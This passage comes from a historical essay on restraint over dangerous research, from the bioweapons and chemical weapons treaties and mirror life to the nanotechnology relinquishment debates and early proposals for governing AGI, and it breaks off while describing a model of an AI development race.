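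That admission gave governments a reason to add verification to the convention, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations ended without a protocol. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, while their visits could expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection had some force, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a state can destroy its stocks and regrow them from a single vial. Inspectors therefore have no equivalent of the nuclear agency's significant quantity to measure. Still, a duty to admit visitors might have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder to hide.

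States resumed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022 by setting up a working group. Its mandate includes possible legally binding measures, according to Arms Control Today (2024). In August 2026, CBW Events (2026), which reports on the meetings, counted 50 working days spent on matters of substance and ten left before the group was due to report to a conference in 2027. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

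### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants, under procedures that let a company cover equipment or documents unrelated to the inspection. The chemical industry helped negotiate those procedures and supported the treaty, which weakens the claim that inspection must expose companies' trade secrets. By July 2023, member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

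A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, which can begin within 12 hours of notification (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). In the treaty's first 25 years, no state used this power. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

Syria put the system under much greater strain. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and the attacks continued. When a joint investigation with the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Members of the chemical weapons organisation, where no state has a veto, then voted to let its own staff identify attackers. In 2021 they suspended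 Syria's voting rights, but Russia still protected Syria from stronger action by the Security Council. Inspectors got broad cooperation only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

The organisation could do less against Russia itself. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. In November of that year, Wasil noted that there had been no official investigation. Laboratories working for the organisation confirmed a riot-control agent, which the treaty bans in war, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but the finding did not establish who had used it. Russia had already lost its seat on the executive council but remained a member of the organisation.

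The inspectors failed to stop Syria from using chemical weapons, but they established publicly what it had done, whereas the outside world learned the scale of Biopreparat only through a defector. Wasil expects any agreement on AI to weaken in the same way when great powers quarrel. He therefore thinks its purpose should be to gain time for research on controlling advanced systems, not to delay those systems forever.

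### Later tests of restraint

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They did this partly to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Research that gives an organism new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and sent future proposals to a review panel whose members it did not name.

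A broader oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts. The resulting policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work. Researchers must attest in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Infectious disease experts object that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

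Fifty years after the NIH guidelines, oversight still has a gap for privately funded research. The administration acknowledges in a footnote that extending the ban to all research, regardless of funding, would take a new statute. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later seek federal money. The ban also excludes purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

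The birth of gene-edited babies showed that one person needs little to break a scientific norm. In 2015, scientists at an international summit agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the safety questions were settled and there was broad social consensus. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, but none stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but there is no worldwide treaty against it.

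Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria before anyone can make them. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, published a warning in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. They thought it could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

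An article in Think Global Health explained why Asilomar's biological containment would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, which would guard against accidents, but someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the dependence. The safeguards built into open-weight AI models can be removed in a similar way.

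The restraint has held so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be building a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and so denies it federal funding. According to Ecoticias, a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and two private American funders have refused to support the work. No treaty yet bans the creation of mirror organisms, but an international group that includes the president of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute is drafting policy recommendations, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes.

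There is less agreement about the steps towards a mirror cell. Mirror-image proteins may make durable medicines, and chemists can produce them without any living organism. Larger mirror-image components, such as the machinery cells use to make proteins, would help drug research but also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, admit that nobody has settled where the red lines should go, and warn that some scientists have an interest in protecting their own work. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* also reported dissent from the biologist Andrew Ellington.

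In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that rules that adapt to new evidence, as the NIH's did, would fail for mirror life because it might be too late to contain it once the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to seek restraint jointly with China, and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. They think an alliance that excluded China could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

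### The five questions applied to AI

Biological research has rarely depended on a scarce material that governments could control, as they can uranium. In the 1970s the NIH used its control over grants instead, which worked while scientists depended on them. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants similar power over them has to pass a law or control the chips. The closest equivalent of the chip in biology today may be made-to-order DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking lawmakers to require DNA sellers to screen orders, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). They feared that AI would give more people the knowledge to make a biological weapon.

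AI is harder for outsiders to detect than chemical weapons but easier than biological weapons, the subjects of the two treaties. A large training run is hard to hide, as is usually true of producing chemical weapons in quantity. But a data centre, like a fermenter, looks much the same from outside whatever it is used for, and a copy of a model's weights is about as easy to hide as a vial of a biological agent.

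Fewer groups develop frontier AI than worked in molecular biology in 1974, which should make bargaining easier. But AI developers are richer and compete for customers as well as credit. The biologists also had less reason to cheat on their moratorium, since they could gain little from a result without publishing it, whereas an AI company can profit from a method it never discloses.

Berg and his critics disagreed about the size of the danger, but they could agree on experiments that would help settle the question, such as testing whether the bacteria survived in the gut. A short pause was worthwhile because the participants knew roughly what results they were waiting for. AI researchers have no equally accepted test of whether a more capable system will stay under control, and good results from a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one.

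AI differs most from mirror life in how much people would give up by holding back. Drug makers can get mirror molecules by other means, so they would lose little by giving up the organism. Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel, because its defenders expect the dangerous experiments themselves to bring public benefits. The United States has moved from a pause on that research to case-by-case review and then to a funding ban within twelve years.

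### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers later followed the same model at the same site. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought together more than 100 researchers, executives and others at Asilomar. They agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Under the principles, developers should cooperate so that a race does not lead them to cut corners on safety, systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

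The Asilomar AI principles resemble the 1975 statement much less than their name suggests. The biologists listed experiments, assigned precautions to each and deferred the most dangerous, and within sixteen months a funding agency was enforcing a version of their scheme. The AI principles ruled out no particular experiment and made nobody responsible for checking compliance. The safety frameworks that AI companies later wrote for themselves, which set stronger protections for more capable models, are closer to the biologists' scheme.

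Some critics thought even the original Asilomar conference was a poor way to make public policy. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut has since argued that by treating the issue as one of laboratory safety, the participants kept for themselves the question of which research society should want. Both objections apply more strongly to AI companies, because their staff would be judging products they are paid to build, and many of them own shares in the companies.

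The biologists had some financial interest too. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patent eventually earned more than $200 million. But most of the participants worked for public institutions and could speak freely. Berg wrote in 2008 that this had been essential, and that a similar effort would be much harder in fields where many of the scientists worked for companies.

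About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference. The organisers invited ethicists, security specialists and others as well as biologists, and this time the agenda included biological weapons and the use of AI in biology. Like the first meeting, it had no legal authority. Afterwards, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a plea that nobody create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the signatories, both scientists, nevertheless concluded in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" without government policy behind it.

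## 1986 to 2008: Nanotechnology and the proposal to give up dangerous research

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published a popular book about nanotechnology, the engineering of structures measured in billionths of a metre. The book described a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had been deciding about experiments they could already perform. From that year, a smaller group than the one at Asilomar argued about how to control such a machine.

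In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler contrasted ordinary manufacturing, which cuts, melts and moulds matter in bulk, with a future method that would place atoms a few at a time. He called the machines that would do this assemblers, and the method became known as molecular manufacturing. His main evidence was the living cell, where ribosomes make proteins by joining small molecules in the order set by a strand of RNA. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins that could do similar work, then use them to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond. An assembler would hold a workpiece and, controlled by a program, repeatedly bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and let it bond there. It could make almost any stable structure, including another assembler. He thought all this would arrive within ten to fifty years.

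One assembler would take far too long to make anything large, so Drexler proposed that assemblers copy themselves first. He estimated that a complete replicator, with its arms, instruction tape and computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and he rounded this up to a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy would do the same, so the number of replicators would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion. In less than two days they would weigh more than the Earth, if their raw materials did not run out long before that.

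Drexler feared that replicators able to feed themselves outdoors, such as artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything, might outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field nicknamed this prospect grey goo. Estimates based only on doubling time overstate the speed, because taking living matter apart and rebuilding it uses energy and gives off heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas made a first attempt to calculate these limits. He estimated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so anyone monitoring for them could find them sooner.

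### Why Drexler expected a ban to fail

Drexler took the danger seriously but argued against trying to stop the research. He reasoned that if one scientist refused, others would carry on, and that a ban in one country would pass the lead to someone else. He also thought a popular movement could succeed only where people were free to protest, so it would favour repressive states.

Drexler considered a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but saw two obstacles. The first was that he could see no natural place to stop. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits. Negotiators can define a ban on nuclear weapons more easily because the weapons need rare isotopes. The second obstacle was that violations would be hard to detect. Inspectors can find a reactor, but replicators would be microscopic and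 AI software intangible, and he asked how anyone could be sure about "some hacker in a basement". A single power could try to impose a ban by force, but it would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, give up the technology itself, and then watch the whole world indefinitely.

Drexler wanted the democracies to stay ahead instead. They would develop the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, delay the most dangerous applications, and use the time to build "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would work like an immune system. He also considered developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union. He argued that verifying a ban would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories so closely that the two sides might as well work together. The American consultants of 1946 had reasoned similarly about uranium plants. But Drexler thought the democracies could manage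 without Soviet help if they stayed strong and avoided threatening anyone. That was optimistic, since American promises had not reassured Moscow in 1946.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from Drexler's book. He had enjoyed it in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 one of them told him that single-molecule electronic components had become practical, and he reread it with more alarm.

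*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article in *Wired*, treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem, at a time when proposals aimed at artificial general intelligence alone were only beginning to appear. Engineered organisms, assemblers and intelligent robots could all copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could grow. Building a nuclear weapon had required scarce material and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would eventually require little except knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Companies were developing them for profit, through many steps that each looked sensible. He expected assemblers within 20 years and thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

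Joy rejected Drexler's shields because he doubted they could be ready in time and because a shield might attack the biosphere as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He considered relinquishment the only realistic alternative and defined it as limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which the treaties on biological and chemical weapons later extended. This precedent was weaker than he suggested. The United States hardly needed biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and it did not give up microbiology. The Soviet Union had also developed biological weapons through Biopreparat despite signing the biological treaty.

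Joy conceded that verification would be difficult, because commercial and military work in these fields were hard to separate. He proposed a system similar to the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering companies and computer networks. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it offered no model for inspection. Joy also proposed that scientists take an oath, as doctors do, and report colleagues who broke it. He did not specify which research should stop, whereas Berg's committee had named particular experiments, so every laboratory knew whether the request applied to it.

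### Kurzweil's narrower version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, published a reply that October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that self-replicating machines were feasible and dangerous, and said he often defended Joy against people who thought otherwise. But he disagreed with Joy about how much research to give up. He argued that no government could close down nanotechnology, because it consisted of many unconnected projects that were all making things smaller, and that abandoning biotechnology would deny treatment to people with cancer. He also argued that a broad ban would push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and that terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the expertise.

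Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only specific dangerous designs. They would not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment, or any replicator that carried its own instructions. Under a scheme that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture, each machine would receive its instructions from a secure central server, so operators could prevent unwanted copying. He also wanted regulators, defensive technology and police surveillance.

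Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which also copy themselves, as evidence that this could work. Defences had improved along with the viruses, and he estimated the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers. But after a virus attack, programmers can study it, repair the software and restore lost files. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator, which is true, but their response would help only if they survived the first one.

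How much research a ban drives underground depends on what the work requires. If one trained person with ordinary equipment can do it, Kurzweil's warning is convincing. If it takes a large plant and hundreds of specialists, a ban makes it slower and more expensive even for people who ignore the law, although Biopreparat shows that a determined state can still do it. Kurzweil's narrower rule, a ban on free-living replicators, has the same weakness, since anyone willing to defy a ban on nanotechnology would defy this one too. But honest researchers lose little by obeying it and can keep working on defences.

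Other critics rejected relinquishment more completely. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo (Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reprints excerpts). This is a good argument against abandoning a whole field, but it matters less for a machine designed to eat plants, because nobody needs to weigh the benefits of chemistry to decide against building one. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than the technologies to be relinquished, and that enforcing relinquishment would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

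### Guidelines, an administration or a moratorium

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, held a workshop on safety rules in February 1999. Participants were still debating whether to publish the results when Joy's article appeared. They released a first public version in June 2000, after a discussion in which Joy suggested using insurance requirements to give developers a financial reason to comply.

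By the fourth version, in 2004, the rules were scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5. One rule for researchers reads: "Any use of self-replicating systems is avoided except in approved and controlled circumstances." Companies were to make any replicators "incapable of replication in any natural environment" and "incapable of evolutionary change". One way to prevent evolution was to encode a replicator's instructions so that any copying error would destroy them. Companies were also to encrypt the instructions for manufacturing devices and keep records that auditors could follow.

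The Foresight Institute cited the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as proof that self-regulation could work. But unlike the NIH, which could withhold a grant, Foresight had nothing to withhold, and it did not specify who would do the approving under its rule about "approved" circumstances. The guidelines' participants did not endorse a treaty, partly because a ban that was 99.99% effective might leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Those same people could ignore voluntary guidelines even more easily. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) largely accepted this, writing that a determined adversary could get around most such rules. He hoped that later versions would be specific enough to become law, but admitted that talk of long-term risks and regulation had made industry reluctant to accept the guidelines.

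The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, wanted more than guidelines. It worried that people could use molecular manufacturing to make weapons secretly or in large numbers. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, by Phoenix and Treder, proposed a "nanofactory", a fairly large, self-contained machine that many people could use without being able to take over its workings. A central authority would control what it could make, and restricted design software would let users invent products within safe limits. AI companies now use a similar arrangement when they sell access to a model but keep its weights to themselves.

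In October 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called for an international body to administer molecular nanotechnology. "We don't need it today," Treder said in the group's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), but he warned that the technology might arrive before such a body was ready. He expected that designing the body would be extremely difficult and that getting governments to adopt it would be even harder, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). The plan resembled the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, but nanotechnology had no equivalent of uranium for an authority to control. The authority would have had to control the nanofactories themselves, which would have been possible only if nobody else learned to build one.

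In 2002 the ETC Group, an activist organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" (Foresight Institute, *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*). Its report of January 2003 went further and demanded an end to all research on molecular manufacturing and a United Nations effort to monitor corporations, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology objected that a shutdown would create a black market. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* pointed out that ETC's own director believed the technology might end hunger and disease, which the moratorium would delay.

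The ETC Group had a stronger case about materials that companies were already selling, because anyone could check it without first deciding whether assemblers were possible. In April 2003, its *Size Matters!* reported that manufacturers were increasing production of nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes, although there appeared to be no government rules in Europe or North America to protect workers or consumers from them.

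### Feasibility, and the law on ordinary nanomaterials

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule, thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. An assembler would have to control all the atoms around the point of reaction, but its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, and the assembler could not release them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed to hold each atom separately. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react on their own, as they do in a ribosome.

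*Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would position molecules mechanically and would not need water. Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such machines would be, or what they could make, and recommended more experiments.

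Drexler had meanwhile changed his mind about self-replicating machines. In June 2004 he and Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need them, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported. Small tools fixed in place in a factory would be simpler and more efficient, and a tool removed from the factory would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. Somebody might still build a runaway replicator on purpose. But by 2006 Jacobstein thought the main risk was what the factories might produce, including cheap weapons in large quantities, and a treaty written in 2000 to control replicators would not have covered that.

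The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field, and their July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, separated the two debates. The academies saw no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were more worried about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, because a substance can become more reactive or more toxic when its particles are very small. They rejected a general moratorium but recommended that factories treat these materials as hazardous, that regulators treat a nanoparticle form of a known chemical as a new substance, and that independent scientists assess such ingredients before companies put them in consumer products.

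Governments mostly adapted existing law, as Jacobstein had expected, and it was a workable starting point. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that the European Union's chemical, worker-protection and product laws already covered nanomaterials in principle, though officials needed better tests to apply them. The EU later added duties specific to nanomaterials, including labelling them in cosmetics. The US Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary reporting programme in January 2008, which failed because companies had little to gain by taking part. A year later the agency estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market, and in 2017 it made reporting compulsory.

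### What an unbuilt machine can show about AI

Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book. This doesn't show that relinquishment works, because scientists never agreed to relinquish anything, or that the guidelines worked, because no laboratory was close to breaking them. It also doesn't prove that the warnings were wrong, since Drexler's fifty years don't end until 2036, although Joy's 20 have passed. The case is better evidence of the problems with writing rules early. Drexler revised his account of the dangerous design within four years of the first guidelines, and the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed too. In a conversation published by the funder Open Philanthropy (2015), he observed that the word now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices. A law against nanotechnology might therefore have restricted products such as sunscreen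 without covering nanofactories.

AI regulators have an easier task with existing systems than with superintelligence, because they can measure the compute behind a model, test whether it helps people break into computers, and investigate accidents. This work is more like the regulation of nanoparticles than like the Foresight guidelines. Nobody has built superintelligence and its design is unknown, so a rule that depends on a particular picture of how it will work could become outdated as quickly as the rules about replicators did. Mirror life falls somewhere in between, because nobody has built a mirror bacterium but biologists can already say exactly what one would be.

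One of Drexler's two objections to a ban has proved right for AI, where research has advanced in small, profitable steps with no obvious stopping point. His other objection, about the hacker in a basement, has so far been mostly wrong, because such a hacker could copy a finished frontier model but not train one.

The case also weakens the common argument that restraint is futile because a technology will be developed anyway. Drexler thought assemblers were "almost inevitable" without worldwide destruction or controls, because each step towards them would pay for the next, and Kurzweil thought miniaturisation would lead to nanotechnology just as surely. But the rewards went to better materials and smaller chips, and assemblers received little money. Assemblers may always have been impossible. If they were possible, a dangerous technology went undeveloped for decades without a ban because few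 people would fund it, whereas AI companies have plenty of investors.

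## 2000 to 2022: The first dispute over regulating AI research, and models of a race

At the start of the century, nobody knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person, including tasks its designers never planned for. Few people would fund it either, which put it in much the same position as Drexler's assembler. Joy had wanted to give up research on intelligent machines as well as nanotechnology, while Kurzweil had wanted to give up only specific dangerous designs. Later writers concentrated on AI and disagreed mainly about how much cooperation planners could count on.

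### Plans that need everyone and plans that need a few

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of MIRI, classified plans for avoiding disaster according to how much cooperation they require. A local plan needs one group with enough talent and money to finish a specific task. A majoritarian plan needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's AI researchers, to act in a certain way. A unanimous plan fails if even a few people refuse. Yudkowsky thought unanimous plans were impossible, and that halting a technology usually required one. In his view, majoritarian plans sometimes worked, but they took decades and some luck. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but far easier than changing world politics.

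Yudkowsky thought regulation could work if no single AI could do catastrophic damage. A law might then make researchers publish their safety plans or penalise those whose systems caused harm, and it would be enough for most of them to comply. But he expected AI to gain intelligence in sharp jumps once it could improve itself, so that the first system past some threshold would decide the outcome for everyone. Even if nearly all researchers obeyed a law, it would then give no protection against the one who didn't. He favoured a local plan, in which a small group would learn how to build an AI with reliably benevolent goals and finish it before anyone finished one built carelessly.

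The argument depends on how many people could build the dangerous system. If any good programmer could do it at home, a ban would need the consent of everyone with a computer. If it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a ban still needs unanimous consent, but only from a few companies and the governments that control them, perhaps ten parties in all. Frontier AI has turned out to be very expensive, and by 2023 Yudkowsky himself was calling for a worldwide halt.

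The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, agreed that nobody could stop the technology but thought Yudkowsky's benevolent superintelligence was far beyond current science. He proposed first building a more limited "AI nanny", about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to prevent the development of dangerous technologies. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which people would have had time to design properly. In a journal article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a permanent version.

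When critics told Goertzel that his plan would require a world government, he replied that it "sort of" would. Either one party would install the AI nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they did. He proposed something this drastic because he thought regulatory agencies were too slow and unsophisticated to enforce even Kurzweil's narrow form of relinquishment. But the nanny couldn't regulate anything until somebody had built a machine smarter than any person, given it power over the world, and specified its goals correctly. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect way to specify the goals. He would instruct the machine to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its instructions, but he conceded that it might misunderstand this instruction as well.

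Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, put more faith in agreements between developers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more money for safety, make violent conflict less likely and let teams share ideas about controlling their systems. He proposed the norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, which the Asilomar AI principles later adopted almost word for word. A company could act on this norm by promising early on to share any profits above an enormous figure. The promise would cost little at the time, because such profits would still seem so unlikely. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) added that the world should keep the option of stronger central control in case nothing weaker could prevent a catastrophe.

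### The case for and against regulating research

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a long survey of proposals, describes several that would have given an official body power over research. Yampolskiy and a colleague had suggested review boards, like those that universities use for medical experiments, which could supervise AGI projects, limit their funding or ban them. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid any scientific project posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan, by Grant Wilson, was for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate or suspend it. Others preferred subsidies, including the law professor John McGinnis, who wanted governments to leave AGI research alone and pay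 for work on making it safe.

The survey's objections to regulation cover most of the points raised in the later debate. A treaty would have to cover every capable country, and a country that stayed out might gain a decisive lead. Researchers who thought the danger exaggerated might obey the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose. Companies and other interest groups would lobby for rules that favoured them. The economist James Miller feared that a government losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner.

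Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure that people could develop AGI in secret. Several writers had claimed that this would be far easier than secretly developing nuclear weapons, since AGI needed much less infrastructure. The survey points out that leading-edge technology research usually takes large investments, which outsiders might detect. It also mentions the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that governments could regulate the few, very expensive factories that make advanced chips.

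Timing was another difficulty. Most academics did not yet take the danger seriously, so Goertzel and a co-author thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible, as the Soviet satellite of 1957 had done for space flight. But full AGI might follow soon afterwards, and arms treaties take years to negotiate. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the closest thing to such a moment.

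Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, though they could not say which kind would work best. Many technologies had come under international rules, and they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment because they knew of no general-purpose technology that societies had given up for good. Supporters of relinquishment cited the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers had substitutes for both, and there is probably no substitute for AGI.

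### Can a law define AI?

The survey also reported a simpler objection, that nobody had found a clear line between AGI and ordinary software. In 2016 an expert panel extended this objection to AI as a whole. It was the first of the panels that Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence convenes every few years, and it advised against regulating AI as a single subject because nobody had clearly defined the term. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* quotes the passage with approval. The panel's other reason was that risks differ from one use to another. A self-driving car can run someone over, while a program that screens loan applications can discriminate, and the same inspector would probably not know how to check both.

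In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) still expected governments to need new laws in particular industries, though it did not want rules that were merely "more" or "stricter". It relied partly on a study of privacy law, described in AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*. In Spain and France, detailed rules had encouraged companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany had set vaguer goals but demanded transparency and enforced the law seriously, and companies there had hired specialists and taken more responsibility for privacy. This is decent evidence about how to write a rule, but weak evidence about whether to require permission for research that might cause irreversible harm, because a company that breaches privacy can usually correct its practices afterwards.

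A law can also regulate AI without defining it. The consultants of 1946 listed the activities that could lead to a bomb rather than defining atomic physics, and Berg's committee named types of experiment and left the rest of biology alone. Compute thresholds and tests of hacking ability can similarly identify which AI work to regulate. They are imperfect, but officials can revise them. The panel's preference for regulating industry by industry also leaves a gap, because a general model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous before any hospital or bank has used it, and no existing industry regulator is responsible for it at that stage.

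The panel was thinking about AI in a typical North American city in 2030, so it had little reason to consider a race to build one extremely powerful system. Other researchers had already begun to study such a race mathematically.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, from 0 to a maximum of μ, which represents its skill and resources. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

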